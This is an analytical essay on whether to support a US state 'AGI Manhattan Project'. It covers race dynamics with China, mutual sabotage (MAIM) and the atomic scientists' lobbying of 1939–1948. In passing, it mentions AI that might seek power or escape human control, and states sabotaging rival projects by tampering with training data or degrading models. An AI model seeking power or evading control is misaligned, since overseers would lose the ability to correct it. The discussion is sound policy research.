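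Whether to oppose a state project depends on how likely misalignment is to cause a catastrophe. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of doom from misalignment below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who puts it at 50% might accept a much larger risk of dictatorship to reduce it, if they also believed that a single project would be better at alignment.

Forethought rejects the claim that centralization is inevitable, but it doesn't suggest that advocates should concentrate on preventing it. It thinks the difference between having one project and having several is much smaller than the difference between good and bad versions of either scenario. It would therefore rather work on measures that help in both cases, such as ways to prevent secret loyalties, which in practice is closer to shaping a project than to resisting one.

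### Opposing AGI itself

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that regards human extinction as the likely result of building superintelligence soon. Their main objection to a US project is that it would race to build systems that nobody knows how to control. They compare four scenarios:

- In *Off Switch and Halt*, countries build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development. They then use them to halt frontier work until researchers have good reason to think it is safe to resume, which might take decades.
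- In the *US National Project*, the American government races to build superintelligence and tries to gain control over AI development worldwide.
- In *Light-Touch*, private companies carry on much as they did in 2025, with limited government intervention.
- In *Threat of Sabotage*, countries slow each other down by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead.

Barnett and Scher use their own judgement to rate each scenario on the risk that people lose control of AI, that someone misuses it, that it leads to war, and that it locks in something terrible, such as a global dictatorship.

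| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

They conclude that every scenario except a halt carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. They list seven ways in which a national project could fail, including an insufficient lead, war, misalignment and an authoritarian power grab, and say that any one of them would stop it from achieving its goals. If the project had a 90% chance of avoiding each and the risks were independent, its chance of avoiding all seven would be about 48%. Some failures would be fairly harmless, though. For instance, a project that ran out of computing power might just stall.

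This is a weak argument for leaving AI to private companies. Barnett and Scher call the Light-Touch scenario "extremely unsafe", and they doubt Forethought's claim that having several developers would spread power. They expect enormous economic inequality even with many companies, and think people could still use AI to seize power, for example by extortion. They partly agree with Forethought, though, because they rate bad lock-in as a smaller risk under Light-Touch than under a national project. They rate a national project as better than Light-Touch only at preventing misuse, so an advocate who is mainly worried about terrorists with biological weapons might choose it.

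I have two reservations about Barnett and Scher's comparison. Their national project is a race for global dominance, so the ratings apply less to a state project whose leaders were willing to stop. And the low ratings for a halt are for a world that has already agreed on one and can enforce it. They acknowledge that this would be difficult, but advocates choosing what to campaign for need to know how likely a halt is, as well as how safe it would be.

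People who oppose building AGI may want a very powerful state, because governments could only halt its development if they tracked advanced chips, inspected data centres and stopped companies from training certain models. Barnett and Scher point out that a national project could make a halt easier, since there would be fewer developers to stop. If its leaders decided their plan was too dangerous, they could redirect the project to enforcing a halt.

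Kokotajlo tries to address both objections with a plan to slow AI research while other companies and countries catch up. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan requires strong governments, but it doesn't require any of them to build AGI.

We can find out which objection someone holds by asking what they would think if the government took over every frontier lab and shut down all training runs. Barnett and Scher might well be pleased, at least if other countries did the same. Someone who mainly fears state power would want to know who could restart the runs.

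## Do calls for an AGI Manhattan Project intensify the race with China?

Supporters of a state AGI project say the United States needs a long lead over China to have time to be careful. Opponents say that pursuing that lead would make China hurry and leave both countries with less time. Both could be right, because a public call for a project, an announced project and a fast project have different effects.

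When a commission or a campaigner calls for America to race to AGI, the call can affect China only by changing what Chinese leaders think the United States intends, because it gives nobody more chips or engineers. An announced project is harder to dismiss as talk because it has a budget, a director and building sites, and the government that announced it will find it embarrassing to stop. How far ahead the United States gets depends on the project's actual speed, whatever anyone has said about it.

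A president might announce a project that then stalls in contract disputes, and China could react to the announcement even though the United States had gained no lead. Or the labs might speed up under ordinary defence contracts without any announcement. Safety advocates have some influence over the public debate but very little over a project's speed, so those who call for a project because they think a fast one would be good may get one that is announced but slow.

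### How going faster could reduce racing

Hadshar and Davidson's research note for Forethought includes the argument that speeding up American development now, for example by pooling the labs' computing power, might reduce racing overall, because a country with a long lead can slow down later and still be first, and so has less reason to race.

The figures below are invented. They give the number of months each country needs to reach AGI, and illustrate how much depends on China's reaction.

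| Illustrative case | United States | China | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate American labs | 12 | 15 | 3 |
| Merged project, China doesn't react | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Merged project, China speeds up | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Merged project gets stuck, China speeds up | 12 | 10 | −2 |

Here, a successful merger saves the United States three months, so its lead grows only if China's reaction saves China less than that. If the merger saves no time and China reacts anyway, China finishes first.

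Even if China doesn't react, merging gives the world no extra time. If the United States stops at AGI and spends its whole lead on safety, it has until month 15 with or without a merger, because that is when China catches up. But with a merger, American researchers have an AGI to study for six of those months rather than three. This helps if Forethought is right that safety work is particularly valuable between human-level AI and superintelligence. If China speeds up in response, though, the total falls from fifteen months to ten.

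Forethought gives several reasons why the lead might not grow. Besides the bureaucracy, having fewer independent teams might mean fewer new ideas. China might try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. And if Chinese spies stole the model weights in month nine, the theft would wipe out most of the lead however fast the project was.

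Officials also have to be willing to use some of the lead to pause, and if they have told Congress that they need a project to beat China, they will struggle to explain why it should stop for three months. In the example, a merged project that uses one month of a six-month lead has less time to study AGI than separate labs that use two months of a three-month lead. This harm comes from the argument used to win support for the project, so it would occur even if nobody in Beijing had heard that argument.

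Forethought's expectation that racing would intensify is therefore only a best guess, but China certainly could react. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, cites Bloomberg Intelligence's count of nearly 1,000 Chinese large language models. Many are presumably small, but a government that pooled the chips and staff behind the best ones could probably gain several months.

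### Why a long lead might start a war

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that racing to build superintelligence is a mistake even if what supporters of a race believe is true. The paper assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, which would have to include the ability to undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent. It also assumes that states understand this, act rationally and care most about their own survival.

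On those assumptions, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence long before the project succeeded. It might risk a limited cyber or conventional attack on data centres or chip factories if it thought it could prevent escalation. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which the countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. A war game is weak evidence about what real leaders would do, but there is no real case to study.

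They see only three ways for the United States to race without a significant risk of war:

- China might not understand what superintelligence would mean. But then China isn't racing to build it, and the United States has no race to win.
- The United States might hide its progress. Katzke and Futerman think this is unlikely to work, because other countries could monitor the project's energy use, buildings, supply chains and researchers.
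- China might think it had a good enough chance of winning. The race would then have to be so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety.

This is a serious problem for Forethought's paradox. In the example above, a six-month lead gives American researchers time for safety work but may also give China a reason to attack. A one-month lead is less provocative but leaves little time for that work. Better security doesn't solve the problem either. China can keep pace if its spies get into the project, but if security keeps them out, it may decide that only force will stop the project.

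However, Katzke and Futerman treat China's understanding as fixed, and it could change. The United States might start a project while Chinese leaders were still sceptical and be far ahead by the time they changed their minds. Officials with this plan would want as little publicity as possible, so the chance of a head start is a poor reason to call publicly for a Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman's argument also doesn't apply to advocates who want a state project for reasons unrelated to China, such as ending the competition between American labs, though Beijing might not believe this was the real reason.

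Katzke and Futerman think states could avoid a race because each would rather hold back if it expected the other to do so. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* can expect 10*p* from holding back and 1 + *p* from racing (2*p* + (1 − *p*)), so it should hold back whenever *p* is above one in nine.

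That result depends on a state gaining little by racing alone. Some officials might think an American monopoly on superintelligence would be better than mutual restraint, and rate it at 12 instead of 2. Racing would then be worth 1 + 11*p*, which is more than 10*p* however trustworthy the rival is. These officials would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance from China wouldn't change their minds unless they also became more worried about war or losing control.

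Katzke and Futerman also describe beliefs that would lead to a race. In their example, American leaders think there is a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they regard both outcomes as equally terrible, they will go ahead unless something, such as a treaty with inspections, convinces them that the Chinese risk is below 10%. Chinese leaders can make the same calculation about the United States, and an official American commission that recommends "racing to and acquiring" AGI presumably raises their estimate of the chance that the United States will build a superintelligence.

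### Sabotage instead of racing

China might also respond by trying to stop the American project rather than outrun it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine a Manhattan Project that channels AI chips into a compound in the American desert. Satellites could easily see the compound, an enemy could attack it first, and a large share of its top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. They say China would not wait to find out whether the Americans would dominate the world or lose control of their AI.

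Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that feared a rival's project would start by spying on it. It might then blackmail insiders into tampering with the training data, or have hackers quietly degrade the model during training. If that failed, it could openly attack the cooling systems or nearby power plants, and eventually bomb the data centres. Burying a data centre might make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get in.

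In the earlier example, if sabotage delayed the merged project from month 9 to month 16, the United States would finish after China, unless American agents had sabotaged the Chinese project too. Hendrycks and colleagues expect both sides to sabotage each other, and think the resulting stalemate could postpone superintelligence. So in their view, a bid for monopoly could lead to a dangerous confrontation without bringing AGI any sooner.

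They also expect a race to change what risks officials will accept. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Officials who feared losing an AI race might accept a 10% or higher risk of losing control of AI.

For sabotage to work as Hendrycks and colleagues describe, Chinese leaders would have to believe that superintelligence is possible and that it would threaten them whether or not the Americans could control it. They would also need to know roughly how far the project had got and be able to disable it. Satellites can show a building and its power lines, but not what the computers inside are training. This is partly why Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer products. One large project would be easier to find and disable than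 five labs with data centres in many places, which is another reason not to merge the labs.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that leaders would go to war over a rival's AI development. Policymakers with no concrete evidence of superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction, and the authors find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over activity that looks harmless. They are also unsure whether cyberattacks would be enough. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think leaders would be especially likely to take such a risk if a rival's AI was obviously undergoing an intelligence explosion.

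Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that better protection against hackers and other saboteurs could make MAIM more dangerous, because a missile attack would be the only threat left. These are good reasons to doubt that China would bomb a project soon after its announcement, but spying and quiet sabotage are much cheaper than bombing and easier to deny.

Another well-known objection to racing applies regardless of what China believes or can see. The day after the U.S.-China Commission published its recommendation, Future of Life Institute president Max Tegmark (2024) called an AGI race "a suicide race" in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*. Like Barnett and Scher, he thinks nobody knows how to control AGI, and he says a race would leave no opportunity to find out.

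Like them, he objects to building AGI at all, and his statement gives no evidence that calling for a project makes China go faster. He also exaggerates how much experts agree. If Chinese leaders came to share his view, they would have no reason to race but a strong reason to sabotage an American project.

### Was China racing in the first place?

Jacob Helberg, a member of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, told Reuters in November 2024 that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the Commission's report for evidence of this and found none. The report has 793 pages and 344 endnotes but mentions AGI only a handful of times, always where the commissioners recommend that the United States race to build it. The chapter that contains the recommendation, *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), also covers subjects such as genomics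 and batteries.

Lovely looked at the Chinese government's 2017 AI plan, which people often quote for its aim of leading the world by 2030. The plan's target was an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, which Lovely converted to about $190 billion. A commercial forecast already put China's 2030 AI market at $155 billion. Lovely concluded that the plan described ordinary industrial growth, since a country anticipating AGI would presumably expect much more.

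The Commission had also made basic mistakes, such as referring to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. Lovely compared the episode with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles and used the claim to justify a huge build-up. The Soviets turned out to have four intercontinental missiles, while the Americans had dozens. Fear of a German bomb had likewise helped start the original Manhattan Project.

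One reader replied that the technical mistakes didn't matter, which is fair, because they aren't evidence about China. The reader also thought a plan from 2017 was irrelevant, because almost everyone had changed their minds about AI since then and any secret policy of racing would probably be recent. Lovely accepted that public statements prove little, but thought it telling that a commission that wanted a race couldn't produce evidence of one. That failure is some evidence that China wasn't racing in 2024, though the commissioners could easily have missed a new or well-hidden policy.

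Two years later, Rendall and colleagues still don't think China appears bent on racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely believed. Thorbecke, however, reports that Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab thinks many in the West underestimate China's progress in getting AI to improve itself, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it.

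Some people, like Kokotajlo, expect rivals such as China to race hard whatever Americans say. Chinese companies have their own reasons to hurry. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to reach the point where they could "also feel the risks" that American companies were debating. He was talking about how far behind the Chinese developers were, not about a state project.

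If China is already going as fast as it can, a call for an American project does little harm, and merging the American developers would lengthen the US lead. But even if each of China's hundreds of developers is working as fast as it can, they are still competing with one another rather than racing as a state. Beijing could merge the best ones, and Chinese officials who wanted to do that could cite an American Manhattan Project as justification.

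### How China has read American moves

Nobody has publicly shown that American calls for an AGI project, or any project the US government has announced, made China develop AI faster. Most of the available evidence is about how Chinese officials and commentators interpret what Americans do.

The closest thing to a test is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025. CSIS's *The Genesis Mission* explains that the mission aims to use AI to double American scientific productivity in ten years, and that the administration calls it this generation's Manhattan Project. The administration also presents it as a way to restore America's technological leadership against China. But its purpose is to use AI for science rather than to build AGI.

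Chinese readers could learn this from their own media. *美国启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on the business and technology site Huxiu, says the programme isn't about training a bigger chatbot. It reports that the Department of Energy chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications in July 2026, with universities leading 168 of them, and that the White House put federal commitments at over $5 billion. The headline still called the programme the Manhattan Project of the AI age.

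Analysts disagreed about whether Genesis resembles the Manhattan Project. A January analysis from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called it "a nationwide mobilization comparable to the Apollo Program and the Manhattan Project". In the South China Morning Post, Zhang's *Likening Trump’s AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken* argued that Washington was acting as a customer for services it didn't control. A commentary in China-US Focus accepted that the United States wanted to dominate AI, but said the wartime comparison made no sense in a globalized, open-source world. These commentators judged the programme by its contents as well as its name, which suggests that an American slogan won't alarm everyone in China. But they don't necessarily speak for the Communist Party's leaders.

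The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system* (2026) presents a Chinese network of AI tools for scientists as a rival to Genesis, but the timing makes it doubtful that China was reacting to the American project. The Chinese government had announced its "AI+" plan, which included using AI to speed up scientific discovery, in August 2025, three months before Genesis. The same article describes Genesis as Washington's answer. The Chinese system also appeared within weeks of Trump's order, so work on it had probably begun before the order.

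Chinese officials have reacted more clearly to what American companies have already built. On September 13, 2026, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Private labs caused this alarm without a Manhattan Project, so avoiding calls for one won't be enough to keep China calm. But Chen called for stronger AI security, not a Chinese race to superintelligence.

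The Chinese government also says it is worried about losing control of AI. A 2024 safety framework warned that future AI might seek power and compete with humans for control, and President Xi said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". Such statements are easy to make, but in May 2026 the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines that will take companies some effort to follow. They require developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by AI agents. The Straits Times reports that a Chinese diplomat at the United Nations urged governments to approach military AI cautiously, to avoid an arms race.

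Even so, Beijing may still not trust Americans who say they want to slow down. *Chinese Government Dismisses Tech Billionaire Calls for an AI Slowdown as "Fear-Mongering"* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a three-sentence official statement that dismissed warnings from the United States that September. Thorbecke says Beijing sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. So advocates can't assume that campaigning against a Manhattan Project will reassure Chinese leaders, or that calling for one will provoke them.

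Chinese coverage may also soften American messages. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examined Chinese coverage of four Western essays on AI that all prominently discussed competition between the United States and China. Only 43% of the Chinese sources mentioned that competition, and they often softened or left out passages that named China as an adversary. The Chinese public may therefore see a milder call to race than the original, but government analysts can read the original itself.

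The two governments have few good ways to correct a misreading. Trump and Xi's summit produced a channel for reporting AI incidents, but Thorbecke notes that crisis lines haven't always worked. During the 2023 spy-balloon crisis, for example, Beijing declined the Pentagon's call. An incident channel is also meant for things that have already gone wrong, so it would be a poor way to explain a new project's purpose. Advocates who want a state project for its safety benefits would do better to argue for those benefits from the start than to present the project as a way to beat China and hope that diplomats can explain its real purpose later.

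## What did the atomic scientists' campaigns achieve?

Nuclear scientists lobbied the American government about the atomic bomb from 1939 until the late 1940s. Officials listened when they warned that Hitler might build one first, and after the war the scientists helped to take atomic research away from the army. They failed to stop the government from using the bomb on Japan without warning or to prevent a nuclear arms race. The campaigns differed in what the scientists asked for, who could hear them, and how much the government still needed the scientists.

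### The Einstein–Szilard letter

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for years. After two scientists in Germany split the uranium atom, he drafted a letter to President Roosevelt for Albert Einstein to sign. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*, Einstein also helped revise it and decide how to get it to the president. The letter, dated August 2, 1939, warned that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs and hinted that Germany might already be working on them. The scientists' influence came from Einstein's fame and a well-placed friend, the economist Alexander Sachs. Sachs, who advised Roosevelt, delivered the letter on October 11, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005).

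The atomic scientists' early campaign got them a committee and, in February 1940, $6,000 for Fermi's research. Fermi himself saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" in 1939, according to the Department of Energy's official history, *Manhattan Project* (2010).

Vannevar Bush, a government insider who ran a scientific foundation, achieved much more. In June 1940 he needed less than ten minutes to persuade Roosevelt to set up a national defence research committee with Bush as its head. The committee took over the uranium work, and Bush barred foreign-born scientists from membership, which kept out Szilard. Two American reviews in 1941 disappointed Bush because neither concluded that a weapon could be built soon. Then in July he received a report from a British group codenamed MAUD, which estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb and that one could be ready in about two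 years. Bush took these findings to Roosevelt on October 9 and got permission to find out whether the United States could build a bomb and what it would cost. Roosevelt approved the next step in writing in January 1942, when the country was at war.

The letter probably mattered less than its fame suggests, since Bush would have read the MAUD report anyway. But scientists wrote that report too, and American physicists such as Ernest Lawrence had spent months complaining that the official committee was too slow. The scientists' technical judgement influenced officials once it came with a specific plan and a date.

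### A race with Germany that wasn't happening

In June 1945, seven Manhattan Project scientists wrote in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) that they and their colleagues had pressed for the bomb mainly because of the German threat. They said they had lived in "constant apprehension" until the last day of the European war.

Germany had considered a crash programme in 1942 and decided against it. Its experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the arms industry needed the workers and materials. Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have never lifted a finger".

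The scientists did have good reasons to fear a German bomb. German scientists had discovered fission, and a large part of a leading Berlin institute had worked on uranium since 1940. Nobody in America could safely assume that this work would fail. Continuing after the evidence changed is harder to defend. By late 1944, scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, could learn that there was no German bomb project to deter, but Joseph Rotblat was the only one who left for that reason. The work continued even after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

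### Secret appeals for restraint

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr made an early attempt to prevent an arms race by urging Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union, then an ally, about the bomb. Churchill responded that Bohr "ought to be confined" (quoted in Mian, Prager and von Hippel, 2021). That September the two leaders rejected Bohr's proposal and agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan, according to *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, Drueding's 2004 history of the scientists' movement.

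The Franck Report came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where the physicist James Franck chaired a committee that included Szilard. It proposed that the United States demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations, prior to considering its use on Japan. The committee argued that if international control was possible, a surprise attack would destroy the trust it depended on. If control was impossible, the arms race would start "not later than the morning after our first demonstration", and the United States should delay that demonstration because rivals who didn't know whether a bomb would work would join the race reluctantly.

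The committee thought other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, with a great deal of help from spies.

Despite this foresight, the report changed nothing. The Interim Committee, the official group advising on the bomb, had concluded on June 1 that the United States should use it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Franck's committee finished ten days later (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The Franck Report*, 2017). The scientists wrote that the decision shouldn't be left to "military tacticians alone", but a military censor then changed that phrase to "considerations, merely, of military tactics".

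Szilard tried again in July with *A Petition to the President of the United States*, which he and 69 others signed. It asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless the surrender terms had been made public and Japan had been given a chance to accept them. Szilard later said he had known he couldn't stop the attack but wanted the scientists to go on record against it. In a cover letter of July 4, he argued that people condemned ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, and that the scientists would have even less excuse for keeping quiet.

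Szilard sent the petition through official channels. It passed from the physicist Arthur Compton to an army officer, and then to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, who disliked Szilard and kept it until August. An assistant to Secretary of War Henry Stimson then filed it as secret. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

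To follow the rules, the scientists had to rely on the man who most wanted to stop the petition, and appealing to the public would have been a crime. They also had little left to withhold, since the first test had taken place the day before the petition was dated. And the government could say that it had already consulted scientists, because Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton sat on an official advisory panel. Drueding finds that such senior advisers consistently trusted the military more than the younger scientists in the laboratories did.

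### The campaign against the May–Johnson bill

After Hiroshima the scientists could talk about the bomb in public, at least in general terms. On August 12, 1945, the War Department published the Smyth Report, an account of how the project had worked. Groves's foreword threatened severe penalties for anyone who disclosed more without permission, as OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports* notes. Scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and elsewhere formed local associations, but at the War Department's request they said little in public for two months.

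On October 3 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill, drafted for the War Department, to govern atomic energy in peacetime. A part-time commission would control nuclear materials and much of the research, and military officers could hold its two full-time posts. Drueding doubts that the bill was an open attempt at military control, since the president would appoint the people in charge. The scientists also worried about how other countries would interpret it. Howard Curtis, a physicist at Oak Ridge, said a foreign scientist would conclude that the Americans were "getting ready to bomb us in a big way".

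May allowed one day of hearings, on October 9, and heard only from supporters of the bill. Szilard brought copies of the bill to Chicago around the same day. The army had grouped scientists in a few large laboratories, which gave them a ready-made network. The science writer Daniel Garisto describes telegrams from Chicago to Los Alamos and calls from Oak Ridge to New York. Edward Levi, a law professor, helped the Chicago group. By the middle of the month, several scientists were working from a Washington hotel. By the end of October, people from every major laboratory had gathered there in Washington to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which later became the Federation of American Scientists.

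The Federation had a small office and one secretary. Most of its delegates were in their twenties or early thirties, and the laboratories arranged for visitors to meet senators three times a week. Others wrote for newspapers and magazines, gave lectures and spoke on the radio. Their slogan was "No secret; no defense; world control!" According to *A Peril and a Hope* (Smith, 1965), the standard history of the movement, they reasoned that America couldn't keep a monopoly on the bomb, that nobody had an effective defence against it, and that an arms race would probably destroy civilization.

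Some of their seniors disagreed with them. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence signed a telegram endorsing the bill on October 11, and Oppenheimer asked people at Los Alamos, many of whom were loyal to him, not to oppose it publicly. He was less helpful to the bill's sponsors when he told Congress that he didn't know much about it, but that "you could do almost anything" under it. At the other extreme, TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that some scientists talked of breaking the army's security rules to force a showdown.

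The Federation had little money, but its members could teach politicians nuclear physics, which few of them knew, and many people were curious about the men who had made the bomb. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* lists allies with far more members: the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau, the General Federation of Women's Clubs and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a union federation. Their protests won a second day of hearings on October 18, at which Szilard testified. A White House adviser then gave Truman a list of the bill's faults, and the president withdrew his support in November. By December, opposition in the Senate was so strong that the bill didn't come up for discussion.

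### From protest to law

Defeating the bill would have left the army in charge, so the scientists needed another bill to support. Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut chaired a new special committee on atomic energy. The physicist Edward Condon advised it, scientists were its main witnesses, and the senators spent much of November and December learning about atomic physics. On December 20 McMahon introduced a bill that answered the scientists' main objections to the earlier bill. In January a Federation witness told the committee that more than 1,500 Manhattan Project scientists and engineers strongly supported the new bill. Truman endorsed civilian control at the end of that month.

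The politics changed in February 1946, when Canada arrested 22 people on suspicion of passing secrets to the Soviet Union, including some about the bomb. Letters to Congress in support of McMahon's bill almost stopped. Groves said more had leaked in four weeks than in the whole war, partly because of "loose talk among irresponsible scientists". In March Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed a military committee with access to everything the new commission did. The Chicago chemist Thorfin Hogness went to Washington, won the support of General Eisenhower, the army chief of staff, and persuaded Vandenberg to limit the committee to military applications.

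The House then added 71 amendments. One reserved places on the commission for military officers, but the scientists got it removed with another round of telegrams, calls and visits. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946. By Drueding's account, the text had changed a lot since the previous October.

| | May–Johnson bill | McMahon's first bill | Act as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Part-time commission; officers could hold the top staff posts | Full-time civilian commission | Full-time civilian commission |
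| Military role | Potentially dominant | No formal liaison | Liaison committee on military applications |
| Information | Commission could ban the release of anything | Open unless the commission restricted it | Secret unless the commission released it |
| Highest penalty for leaks | 30 years in prison | No higher than under the Espionage Act | Death |
| International control | Not mentioned | Later agreements would override the law | Left possible |

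The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* says that Congress and Truman rejected the first bill because it gave the military too much power, and that the scientists had pushed this argument particularly hard. It cites Smith as well as *The New World* (1962), the commission's official history by Hewlett and Anderson. Commission officials could ask for changes to that history, but they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the scientists' influence.

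According to TIME, some of the protesters had thought that nationalizing atomic research would be a fatal error. Yet the bill they later supported made a government commission the only producer of fissionable material (the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs), whereas the May–Johnson bill hadn't required the state to own that material. In the terms of today's debate, the movement shaped a state project, accepting a government monopoly as long as civilians ran it.

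### What civilian control didn't change

The commission took over the army's bomb programme, which had more than 5,000 direct employees and 50,000 contractors' staff, according to one of its early reports in the OSTI archive. The Act said atomic energy should be used for public welfare and world peace, but subject to "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security". It also let the president order the commission to hand weapons to the armed forces. The civilian commission kept almost all of the bombs under Truman, but the military held almost all of them from Eisenhower's presidency onwards, without Congress having to change that part of the law.

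Civilian control didn't lead to fewer weapons either. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), the next volume of the official history, covers the commission's weapons research and production from early 1947. By the spring of 1948 Louis Ridenour, who had campaigned for McMahon's bill, was writing angrily to the commission's chairman that the commission was afraid to upset conservative congressmen and the armed forces. In 1949 Oppenheimer, Fermi and James Conant, a wartime science administrator, opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but the government overruled them. *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that America's twenty-thousandth bomb wouldn't offset its rival's two-thousandth.

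The new secrecy rules also made it dangerous to be an activist. From 1947, scientists who had taken part in the movement had trouble getting the security clearances they needed for work. The House Un-American Activities Committee accused Condon of associating with spies, and although nobody ever found him guilty, he remained under suspicion for the rest of his career. Activists began to police one another too. Drueding uses FBI files to argue that one of the movement's committees dismissed its director, Daniel Melcher, to remove possible communist influence. By 1950 the movement had more or less collapsed.

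### The failure of international control

Most of the scientists cared more about international control than about who ran the laboratories at home. Officials in Washington listened to them on this too. In early 1946 the State Department appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, one of its senior officials, to draft a plan. The committee set up a board of advisers under David Lilienthal, who ran a public power authority. Oppenheimer was the board's chief scientist, and began by teaching the other members a two-day course in nuclear physics.

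*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that inspectors alone couldn't stop countries from secretly building bombs, because they would have too much to check and few good scientists would want to spend their careers as detectives. It proposed an international authority that would itself carry out the dangerous activities, such as producing fissionable material, and leave safer research to countries and private groups. The report acknowledged that this would probably end the American monopoly sooner, since the United States would have to share its knowledge and eventually some of its plants, but it treated the loss of the monopoly as inevitable.

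Bernard Baruch, a financier Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, added a provision that no country could veto punishments for violators. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs before any system of control began. The talks had deadlocked by the spring of 1948.

Historians disagree about whether American reluctance or Stalin's distrust did more damage. Either way, the scientists' methods had stopped working, because they could visit senators three times a week but couldn't lobby in Moscow, and support from the American public didn't move Soviet leaders. Physicists had more success later in the Cold War, when Americans and Soviets sometimes worked together. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* credits them with helping to limit nuclear tests and missile defences.

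### Belfield's lessons for AI

Haydn Belfield, who researches catastrophic risks, compares Szilard with Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND Corporation analyst who worked on the supposed missile gap with the Soviet Union. Both wrongly believed they were in a desperate race with a totalitarian enemy. Belfield fears that safety researchers will make the same mistake about China and campaign for a sprint to AGI. A sprint that took 0.4% of national income, the Manhattan Project's peak share, would have cost about $84 billion a year when he was writing.

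He first recommends checking whether the other side is actually racing. Useful evidence might include top researchers who suddenly stop publishing, unusual government spending, and the location and use of large amounts of computing power. *Why policymakers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, which Belfield co-wrote, likewise recommends that officials examine such claims dispassionately.

Belfield also warns about secrecy. The 1961 intelligence estimate that disproved the missile gap was classified above top secret, so the myth survived. Ellsberg later wrote that "my clearances had been my undoing", because secret but mistaken estimates had kept him working on the wrong problem. A safety researcher who gets a clearance will learn things that outsiders don't know, but may find it harder to get outsiders to check that information.

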